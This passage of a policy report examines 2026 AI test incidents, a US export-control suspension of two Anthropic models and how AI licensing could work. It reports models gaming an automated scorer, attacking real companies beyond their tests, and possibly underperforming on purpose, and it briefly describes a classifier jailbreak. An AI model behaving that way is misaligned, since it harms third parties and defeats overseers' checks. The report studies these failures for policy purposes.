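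Meta's case prompted the same dispute within two days. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, the testing company involved in Anthropic's July cases, and Irregular denied that the model had escaped or done anything sophisticated. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about an "autonomous attack" and questioned how Meta authorizes tests with reduced safeguards. Her letter and Irregular's denial can be reconciled, because a configuration error explains how the model reached the internet but not why it then attacked a real company. In September, Google confirmed a similar case, reported in The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

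Government testers have also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Staff discovered the activity on July 28, three days after it began, and contained it about an hour later. According to the technical paper quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real harm. A government that tests models itself, as a release gate may require, also takes on this risk.

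The law firm Lowenstein warns that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents had different causes and need different remedies, and notes that none occurred in ordinary commercial use. A government order to cut off customers would not have affected OpenAI's research model, which had no customers. A useful order would have stopped the tests, secured the weights and preserved the records. OpenAI did stop the tests and quarantine the weights, but only after the damage had occurred.

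### Forecasts about the next model

OpenAI also based its response to the incident on a forecast that its coming Astra models might have critical cyber abilities, and it tightened security for them in advance. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff looked for evidence of safe behavior in smaller runs. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays" to its research.

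Forecasts of AI ability usually extend a past trend, so they can be wrong when the trend changes. Extending Epoch AI's trend line in March 2026 would have predicted Mythos Preview's level of skill about seven months too late. Tests of existing models also give some evidence of what they could do later. In AISI's trials, Mythos Preview kept improving with more computing power, up to the limit the institute set, which suggests that the same weights could do more if that limit were raised.

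Forecasting a model's behavior is harder. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's, partly because the company had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated. A clean record in earlier tests is therefore only modest evidence that a later model will behave well.

A forecast of danger is enough to justify measures that would do little harm if it proved wrong, such as notice before training, tests at set points during it and stronger security. Mistakenly halting a training run would do far more harm. A halt is easier to defend since the July incident, in which a model did serious damage before anyone had released it. Even so, the order should specify what evidence would end the halt, as OpenAI's own hold roughly does, because a prediction that some future system will be dangerous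 gives no date by which anyone could show it to be wrong.

### What officials need to establish

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies involved, which have reasons both to overstate and to understate the danger. Saying that a model has a dangerous ability can be good publicity, and CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* reports that sceptics said this of Mythos Preview. After an incident, though, a company would rather blame the test than the model.

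Outside reviewers help, but how much depends on the terms of their access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove nonpublic information from their findings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, also noted that they could examine only a narrow period. The reviewers could not run the main model, and they had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader; it runs for eight weeks at first, covers records from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information.

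Even honest first reports can be wrong. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the agents had broken into Hugging Face for test solutions. The outside reviewers later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. An order based on the first account might have required better protection of answer keys without addressing the cause. This is a reason to keep an emergency order short and review it as the facts come in.

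On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy because the company had shown no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale for training, had not properly informed the people whose data it used and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. The authority could act quickly because it was enforcing existing duties and could list the changes it required. But the order did not address the model's capabilities. A developer could comply with every privacy rule and still release a model that helps people attack hospitals. To stop that model, officials would have to identify a harm and show that an order would make it less likely.

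Reproducing a result helps show whether it was a fluke. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so the original incident was not a fluke. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so that rate may not carry over to real systems. Reruns can also show that a reassuring result was not typical. One of Anthropic's research models had stopped its attack when it recognized that the target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

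Officials should also check which version of a model evaluators tested. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete the institute's second simulated network, which models industrial equipment. Epoch AI notes that a later version, the one partners received, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, so clearing the model based on the first result would have been a mistake.

The case for suspending a model also depends on whether rival models can do the same. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE reports that certain small open-weight models could spot some of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Suspending one model mostly moves its users elsewhere if a competitor's model is equally capable. If the suspended model is well ahead, the suspension protects people for roughly as long as the lead lasts, perhaps several months for Mythos Preview's ability to exploit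 flaws. Defenders can use that time to repair their systems, but only if they keep access to a capable model.

### False alarms and the cost of delay

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

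Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, or about 16%, are dangerous. Most alarms are false because safe models greatly outnumber dangerous ones. If 200 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, about 69% of those flagged by the same test would be dangerous. This is a reason to concentrate tests on models that are already likely to be dangerous, such as those with the largest training runs.

A 16% chance of danger can still justify a suspension. The regulator should suspend a model when

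p × s × H > C

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the harm a dangerous model would do during the suspension period, s is the share of that harm the suspension would prevent, and C is the cost of the delay. The cost includes the work that customers can't do, the security flaws that defenders don't find, and the developer's losses.

In one hypothetical case, suspending a model for a month costs $50 million, and the model would do $1 billion of harm in that month if it were dangerous. If the suspension would prevent all of that harm, its expected benefit is about $155 million, and the regulator should suspend the model even though it is probably safe. If the suspension would prevent only a quarter of the harm because rivals offer the same ability, the expected benefit falls to about $39 million, which is less than the cost, and the suspension is no longer worthwhile.

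A second test can change whether suspension is justified. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous models again but only about 10 of the 98 safe ones. A model that fails both tests has a 62% chance of being dangerous, and suspending it is worthwhile even if that prevents only a quarter of the harm. The regulator should let a model return if it passes the second test, because its chance of being dangerous is then 2%. Running the same test twice would achieve much less, because a safe model that was wrongly flagged once would probably be flagged again.

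Nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm a frontier model might do in a month, and the worst outcomes, such as an epidemic, could do thousands of times more harm than the typical ones. When a plausible harm is that large and irreversible, even a small probability of it can justify a brief suspension. But if officials may simply assume a catastrophe, they could use the same reasoning to suspend almost anything, so they should have to explain how the model in question could cause one.

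### Whether punishing disclosure encourages secrecy

The public knows about most of these incidents because companies reported them. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders then cited the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as grounds for a ban, along with the companies' past pledges to stop development if they could not operate safely. Critics of tough measures warn that if disclosure leads to a suspension or a ban, the next company will not report its incidents.

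A company can keep quiet about safety problems without lying, by running fewer tests, keeping fewer records or ending a search early. After its first review of 141,006 transcripts missed a case, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million. Few outsiders would have known if it had stopped after the first review.

Developers also take a risk by staying silent, though. Hugging Face had detected the July attack, published a notice and called the FBI before OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI could not have counted on hiding its part. The critics' argument is stronger for incidents that no victim noticed, as in Anthropic's cases, and strongest for dangerous abilities that a developer finds in private.

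A government can make reporting compulsory, as California does for critical safety incidents, but the penalty for hiding a problem must outweigh the gain. Suppose that reporting a problem leads to a suspension that costs the company $50 million, and that a hidden problem has a 25% chance of being discovered, which would bring both the suspension and a fine. Hiding the problem then costs, on average, a quarter of the suspension and fine combined, so the fine must exceed $150 million to make reporting cheaper. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which CMS calls "hardly a major disincentive". The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed $150 million for a company with turnover above $5 billion.

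Whistleblower protection raises the chance of discovery, the other part of the calculation. At OpenAI, an internal team had seen signs of trouble weeks before the attack. Employees in that position can tell a regulator what their managers have missed or played down, as long as doing so doesn't put their jobs at risk.

Regulators can also reward prompt disclosure. American aviation authorities generally waive the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. An AI regulator could likewise waive fines, and lift a suspension sooner when the developer provides the evidence and a fix. In the example above, if prompt disclosure halved the cost of the suspension to $25 million, a fine of just over $50 million would make disclosure cheaper than concealment. The waiver should cover only the punishment. A model that is still dangerous has to stay offline however promptly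 the company reported the problem, so companies will still have some reason not to disclose.

None of these replies helps if the company never looks for safety problems. A law that requires companies to report problems must therefore also require them to keep test records and search them, and it must penalize a company that fails to search even when nobody can prove there was anything to find.

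## The 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models and release approval in the United States

In June 2026, US officials decided that an AI model was too risky to leave on sale. Congress had never created a license for AI models or a power to suspend them, so the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export law. By the end of the day, two of the company's models were offline worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a new model at the White House's request. Critics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system that Congress had never voted for.

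### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on June 2, lets developers voluntarily show the government a powerful model before releasing it. Officials had argued for weeks over how strict and mandatory the program should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An abandoned May draft had set aside 90 days for government access, while the final order allows up to 30 days.

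A developer first asks whether its model passes the NSA director's classified threshold for a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" who will receive the model early and use it to make critical infrastructure more secure. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

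The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This prevents officials from using that section as the legal basis for a license, but a later clause preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws. Another clause gives no one a right to enforce the order against the government, so a company could not sue over a breach. The Commerce Department's demand for a license under export law ten days later therefore did not contradict the text, though it was hard to reconcile with the order's promise not to stifle innovation.

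### The June 12 directive

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block answers to requests for dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic had tested these safeguards with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

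Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about the Mythos models because large banks planned to use them. Anthropic got 90 minutes to take the models down, according to sources cited in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official as saying that the administration had first tried to persuade the company to pause the release.

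The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that "until further notice" it had to apply for an individual license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not say what Anthropic would have to change for the requirement to end.

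### How export law reaches a foreign employee in California

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export certain goods, software or technology. The department usually publishes its controls as rules for everyone, but it can also privately notify one company that particular exports need a license, using what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies to stop them from supplying particular customers in China.

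Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown identifies in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the Commerce Department's regulations, allows the department to require a license for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain it.

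If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country, or a "deemed export". For example, when an Indian engineer opens a controlled file in San Francisco, that counts as an export to India. Under an ordinary control aimed at China, the engineer could keep working, because exports to India would need no license. Lutnick's letter covered every destination, so it applied to foreign staff of every nationality, probably including some of the people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

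Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not bar from using them, because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. An email address and a credit card don't prove citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that business customers make the problem worse because many of them call the model from inside their own software. If a sales platform forwards its users' questions to Fable 5, Anthropic sees requests from one corporate account and can't tell whether the person typing is American or Canadian.

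Transformer argues that officials knew all this and used the nationality rule to take Fable 5 off the market. That is probably right, because nobody could build a nationality check for a mass-market product in 90 minutes. An official also said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Attackers of any nationality could threaten those systems, so protecting them would mean keeping the model from everyone.

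### Doubts about the legal basis

Export law was an awkward way to restrict Fable 5, because customers use the model over the internet and do not receive a copy. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. If that is still right, most use of Fable 5 involved no export and needed no license. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. Mayer Brown finds some factual support for the government, since the models' reported hacking skills would plainly interest foreign intelligence services. But concern about China and Russia does not easily explain why the government also required a license for Canada.

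The order was also weak on procedure. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. They asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology, what Anthropic had to do to get the order rescinded, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter does not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

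Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond the 2018 act. It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore did not rule on whether the letter was lawful, and a future Commerce Secretary could send the same letter to another developer.

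### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, but he gave no evidence for it in his letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of one potential jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. It called the jailbreak narrow, meaning it unlocks one specific behavior. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities, and no tester had found one for Fable 5.

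Anthropic also argued that the model had done nothing special. The company gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Kimi is made by Moonshot, a Chinese company, so a Chinese intelligence officer could have done the work in the report without Fable 5. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

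The comparison is a good response to the report, but it only partly addresses officials' reasonable concern about what else the same technique might extract from a far more capable model. A test on easy flaws can't settle that concern, because weak and strong models both pass such a test. Someone would have had to try the technique on hard targets to see whether the safeguards held.

Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor bypass would still leave a user far from anything dangerous. The company also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. When a congresswoman asked about a report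 that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler answered that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Members also asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, and he pointed to CAISI.

On the evidence now public, the jailbreak was too minor to justify a worldwide shutdown of more than two weeks. It might have justified a few days offline while testers found out what the technique could do, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and nobody had much experience with its safeguards in use.

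### How the models came back

Lutnick relaxed the order in a letter of June 26. Anthropic could again give Mythos 5 to organizations on a government list, their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. This order makes sense if the concern is who uses a model. Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers, whom officials could check one at a time, while Fable 5 was open to anyone and depended entirely on its safeguards.

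On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after going offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company also agreed to look for security problems proactively, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

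Anthropic published a fuller list of commitments:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams and reserve computing power for joint security research with the government.
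- It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic promised better safeguards and earlier testing, which are what a regulator of AI safety would want. None of these commitments concerns nationality, whereas a company that had broken an ordinary export rule would have promised to screen its customers. This is further evidence that the government used export law only because it was available.

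The episode also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started to develop one. Anthropic's draft scale covers four things: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can find the technique. Amazon's technique would apparently rate as minor on the first measure, but it could rate as serious on the third because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. With such a scale, Lutnick would still have had to decide what to do, but both sides would have had the same criteria to argue about.

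### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios calls this the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the launch with Sam Altman and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

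Quartz (2026) reports that the preview began on June 26 with 20 partners. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". This is closer supervision than most licenses involve, since the FDA, for example, approves a drug without choosing which pharmacies can sell it.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* calls the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. In the company's own tests, the flagship version, Sol, did not reach the highest level of cyber risk. It found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack from them without help.

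CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer officials' questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model two days later. A White House official disputed that description in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

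Both accounts can be accurate. OpenAI waited although no law required it to. It had been working with officials on the launch since before the June 12 letter, so fear of export controls does not fully explain its actions. But if OpenAI had refused the White House's request in late June, it would have done so while its main competitor's best models were offline on Commerce Department orders.

### The unpublished framework

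Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 the administration announced that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The next day, more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went to the White House to review it.

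The fullest account of that meeting is Gao (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会*, a Chinese-language article for the business news outlet Yicai. It reports that officials told the companies the framework would for now apply only to closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, and not to open-weight models. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so "finished" may have been an exaggeration. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together, and the White House had put no single official in charge.

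The exemption covers open-weight models, for which a check before release matters most because nobody can recall them afterwards. It probably reduces safety only slightly while the strongest models are closed. But if an open-weight developer caught up, it could release its model immediately, while a closed model of equal ability spent weeks in review.

The secrecy is harder to defend. Classifying the tests makes them harder to game, but that doesn't justify hiding who reviews a model, how long they may take, and what happens if they are unhappy with it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. The secrecy favored large companies, which had read the rules and could plan around them, while most open-source developers had not seen them. The framework was still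 unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things that outsiders could not find out, such as which models it covers and whether a developer that takes part may still share a model with foreign governments. Anthropic, for example, had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the British institute before release.

### Releases since August

Two large releases give some idea of how the system works in practice. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, again in stages. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level of its own cyber risk scale. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests and cited its own policy as the reason, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI mentions no government request or clearance in its safety overview. Officials may well have tested Astra under the confidential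 framework, but if they delayed it, neither side has made that public.

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and at first offered it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. The company wanted to gather feedback and improve the model's guardrails before a wider release, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google also said it was taking part in the government's voluntary testing. On November 10, Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

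| Model | Limited release | General release | Days between | Reason given for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 | Government request |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Planned for the "coming days" | A few, as planned | OpenAI's own risk policy |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | November 10 | 13 | Feedback and work on guardrails |

Staged release has become common for models with strong cyber abilities. The practice began when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, before the government asked for it, and a company can have its own good reasons to give defenders access first. A limited release is therefore weak evidence of government control. GPT-5.6 differed in that officials approved its customers.

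### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. It argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, and that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every other developer. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom Gao quotes, described a system of "soft compliance" in which a company cannot realistically refuse once officials see a national security risk.

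A licensing regime normally has five parts: a duty to apply, a standard applicants must meet, someone who decides, a penalty for going ahead without permission, and a way to appeal. The table shows which were present.

| Part | June 12 directive | GPT-5.6 preview | Framework since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | Yes | No, but two White House offices made a request | No |
| Standard | None published | None published | Partly: a cyber threshold, which is classified |
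| Decision maker | Yes: the Commerce Secretary | Partly: officials approved customers, but the White House denies approving the release | Partly: the NSA director decides which models count, but nobody has a formal power to refuse release |
| Sanction | Yes: criminal and civil penalties | None stated | None in the order, though export controls remain available |
| Appeal | No working route: a customer sued, but the case ended without a ruling | None | None known |

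If the letter was lawful, the June 12 directive was a legal license requirement rather than a de facto one, because Anthropic faced prosecution if it went ahead without permission. It applied to one company and two models. It did not protect the applicant with a standard for approval or a right to appeal.

The term "de facto licensing" fits the GPT-5.6 preview well. OpenAI waited for officials though no law required it to, and it expanded access after a source said it had received approval. The White House's denial is correct about the law but does not change what OpenAI did.

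The evidence for the period since August is much thinner. No developer is publicly known to have withheld a model because officials objected. Companies may be giving the government a preview and then launching on their own schedule, as the order describes. The best evidence that the program is hardly voluntary is a threat from Kessler, the official who runs export controls. When a congressman asked him in July how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies that ignore the order's pathway now know what to expect, because his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread.

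The United States had something close to a license system for about four weeks, from June 12 to July 9. Since then it has had a voluntary program backed by a threat. It will be unclear whether the threat still has any effect until a developer releases a powerful model without a preview or someone publishes the framework.

### The case for improvising, and the case against

The main argument for the government's action is speed. Congress had been discussing AI licenses since 2023 without passing a licensing law, and even a regulation takes months if an agency gives notice and invites comments. Commerce stopped access to Fable 5 on the day it sent its letter. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, each day of delay would have given attackers another day with the model. Just Security concedes that one-off private letters may be the only instrument available to the department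 while the government is unwilling to consider broader safety rules. Keeping some details private is also useful in an emergency, because a public order that explained the jailbreak would have taught it to others.

Even the critics accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider a power to restrict models temporarily. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a transparent process set out in a statute. An improvised measure is also easy to undo. The June order lasted 18 days, while a badly written law could remain in force for decades.

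The speed argument has limits. The administration had known about the Mythos models' abilities since April, had tested Fable 5 before its release, and had signed an order on this subject ten days before the letter. It had time to at least outline which failures would lead to a suspension. Speed also justifies only the first few days of the shutdown. By the second week, Anthropic's tests on other models were available, and the case for keeping Fable 5 offline rested on evidence that nobody outside the government could examine.

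The order was broader than it needed to be because officials improvised it from export law. An AI law might have let them require a new classifier within a week, or block cybersecurity tasks and leave the rest of the model running. Under export law, they could only require licenses for foreigners' access or do nothing, and the rule they imposed on foreigners' access led to customers in the United States losing a model.

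Other developers also learned little from the episode about what the government would tolerate. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry, because every known safeguard has some narrow jailbreak. The government did not do so, and it did not explain why. Some observers suspected retaliation, given Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The case began when a large technology company with its own interests in AI complained to a cabinet secretary it could reach. A smaller company with a better-founded worry might not have got a hearing.

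Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, raises a different objection, which applies to release approval whether it is orderly or improvised. She told Axios that companies are under strong commercial pressure to launch, so there will be pressure to finish any required pre-launch test quickly. A model can also leak or do harm inside the company before anyone releases it. She would have officials assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a launch is near. Release approval would not have covered the OpenAI research model that attacked Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

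The government could have fixed several of the defects without waiting for Congress. Lutnick could have set an end date in the letter, described the evidence to Anthropic in writing and listed the changes needed to bring the models back online, much as Italy's Garante did with ChatGPT in 2023. For later cases, Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department publish a technical threshold in a temporary category that its export rules already provide for new technologies. Every developer would then know the threshold, and a company that stayed below it would not have to worry about receiving a similar letter.

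## Licensing by statute

When Anthropic had to apply for a license in June 2026, there was no published standard to meet, no deadline for the government to answer and no date when the requirement would end. A statute could set all three in advance. It could also go further than the June order by requiring developers to get permission before they create a model. American lawmakers have so far proposed only parts of such a system.

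### What a license can cover

A company license covers what stays the same from one model to the next, such as server security, the testing staff and the managers who can stop a project, while a model license covers one model's abilities and safeguards. US aviation regulators use both approaches, certifying an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it and the airline that flies it. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 outline would have required developers to get licenses. Licensing the developer spares officials from repeating the same checks for every release, but a careful company can still produce a dangerous model.

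The law must also say which activity needs permission. If developers need a license to train a model, the government can intervene before a dangerous model exists, but it has nothing to test yet. Regulators would have test results when licensing a release, but by then staff may have used the model for months, and the developer will have spent heavily on it. Nuclear regulators faced the same problem under the older US procedure, in which a utility got a permit to build a reactor and later applied for a license to run it. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island spent about $6 billion and never ran it commercially, largely because state and local officials would not back an evacuation plan. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now also offers a combined license, which settles most questions before construction. An AI agency can't do the same, because most questions about a model can't be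 answered until someone has trained it.

### Before training

A hypothetical developer is planning Model H, a general-purpose model that it expects to reach human level. It first needs a company license, so it submits its security arrangements, its testing procedures and the names of the managers who can halt a run. The standard is a published list of minimum protections, such as limits on who can copy the weights. Officials can apply it without predicting anything about AI. If they refuse the license, they tell the developer what is missing, as the FDA does when it turns down a drug. The developer can keep selling its older models and training small ones, but it can't start a run above the legal compute threshold.

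Even a leading company may have much to fix at this stage. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January at the earliest, which helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The total does not show how many were serious.

Next, the developer applies to train Model H. It submits the planned training compute, sites and data sources, a forecast of the model's abilities based on smaller runs, and a plan for stopping early. Officials can ask whether the developer could contain Model H if it turned out much more capable than forecast, but they can't ask for proof that it is safe. A developer that fails the containment test could shrink the run, move it to a more secure site or appeal.

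The statute should also specify what happens if the agency doesn't answer in time. A US drug company that wants to start testing a new drug on people sends the FDA its laboratory results and trial plan, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. It can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. An overloaded agency lets risky projects through if silence means consent, and holds up safe ones if it means refusal. Consent by silence is defensible for training Model H, because officials will get further chances to stop it, but would be reckless for publishing its weights.

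### During training

The training license would carry conditions, and the test incidents of 2026 suggest at least two. Someone outside the team that built a test environment should confirm that it has no internet connection, and the developer should keep the monitors on the model's reasoning running. If the developer breaks a condition, officials could stop the affected tests until it fixes the fault. Canceling the license over one open network connection would be disproportionate, though repeated breaches might justify it.

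At set checkpoints during training, the developer gives testers a snapshot of Model H and submits its own results with an updated forecast. The model's abilities must stay within what the approved security can handle. If it has become unexpectedly good at breaking into networks, the developer has to tighten security before training continues.

Checkpoints need not delay training much. If a run lasts 100 days and testers need three days for each of four snapshots, pausing the run for every test adds 12 days. Testing while the run continues adds no time unless a result is bad, but the model may be three days further along when officials learn of the problem. A snapshot taken before post-training can look weaker than the finished model, because post-training brings out abilities. Testers would have to give each snapshot a short round of post-training before they could trust a reassuring result.

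Model H must pass another review before staff put it to work. This review matters more for human-level AI than for weaker models, because a system that can do a researcher's job can help build its successor. The developer submits its alignment tests and a list of what the model may do, such as edit training code or launch runs. The model passes if people would notice a harmful action in time to undo it. If it fails, staff can study it in isolation but not use it for the company's work.

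### Release, changes and withdrawal

To release Model H, the developer submits a safety case. Its main claim might be that offering the model through the company's servers will not materially help anyone make a biological weapon. Most of the argument would rest on safeguards, because it is hard to believe that a human-level system lacks the necessary knowledge, and a model can deliberately underperform in tests.

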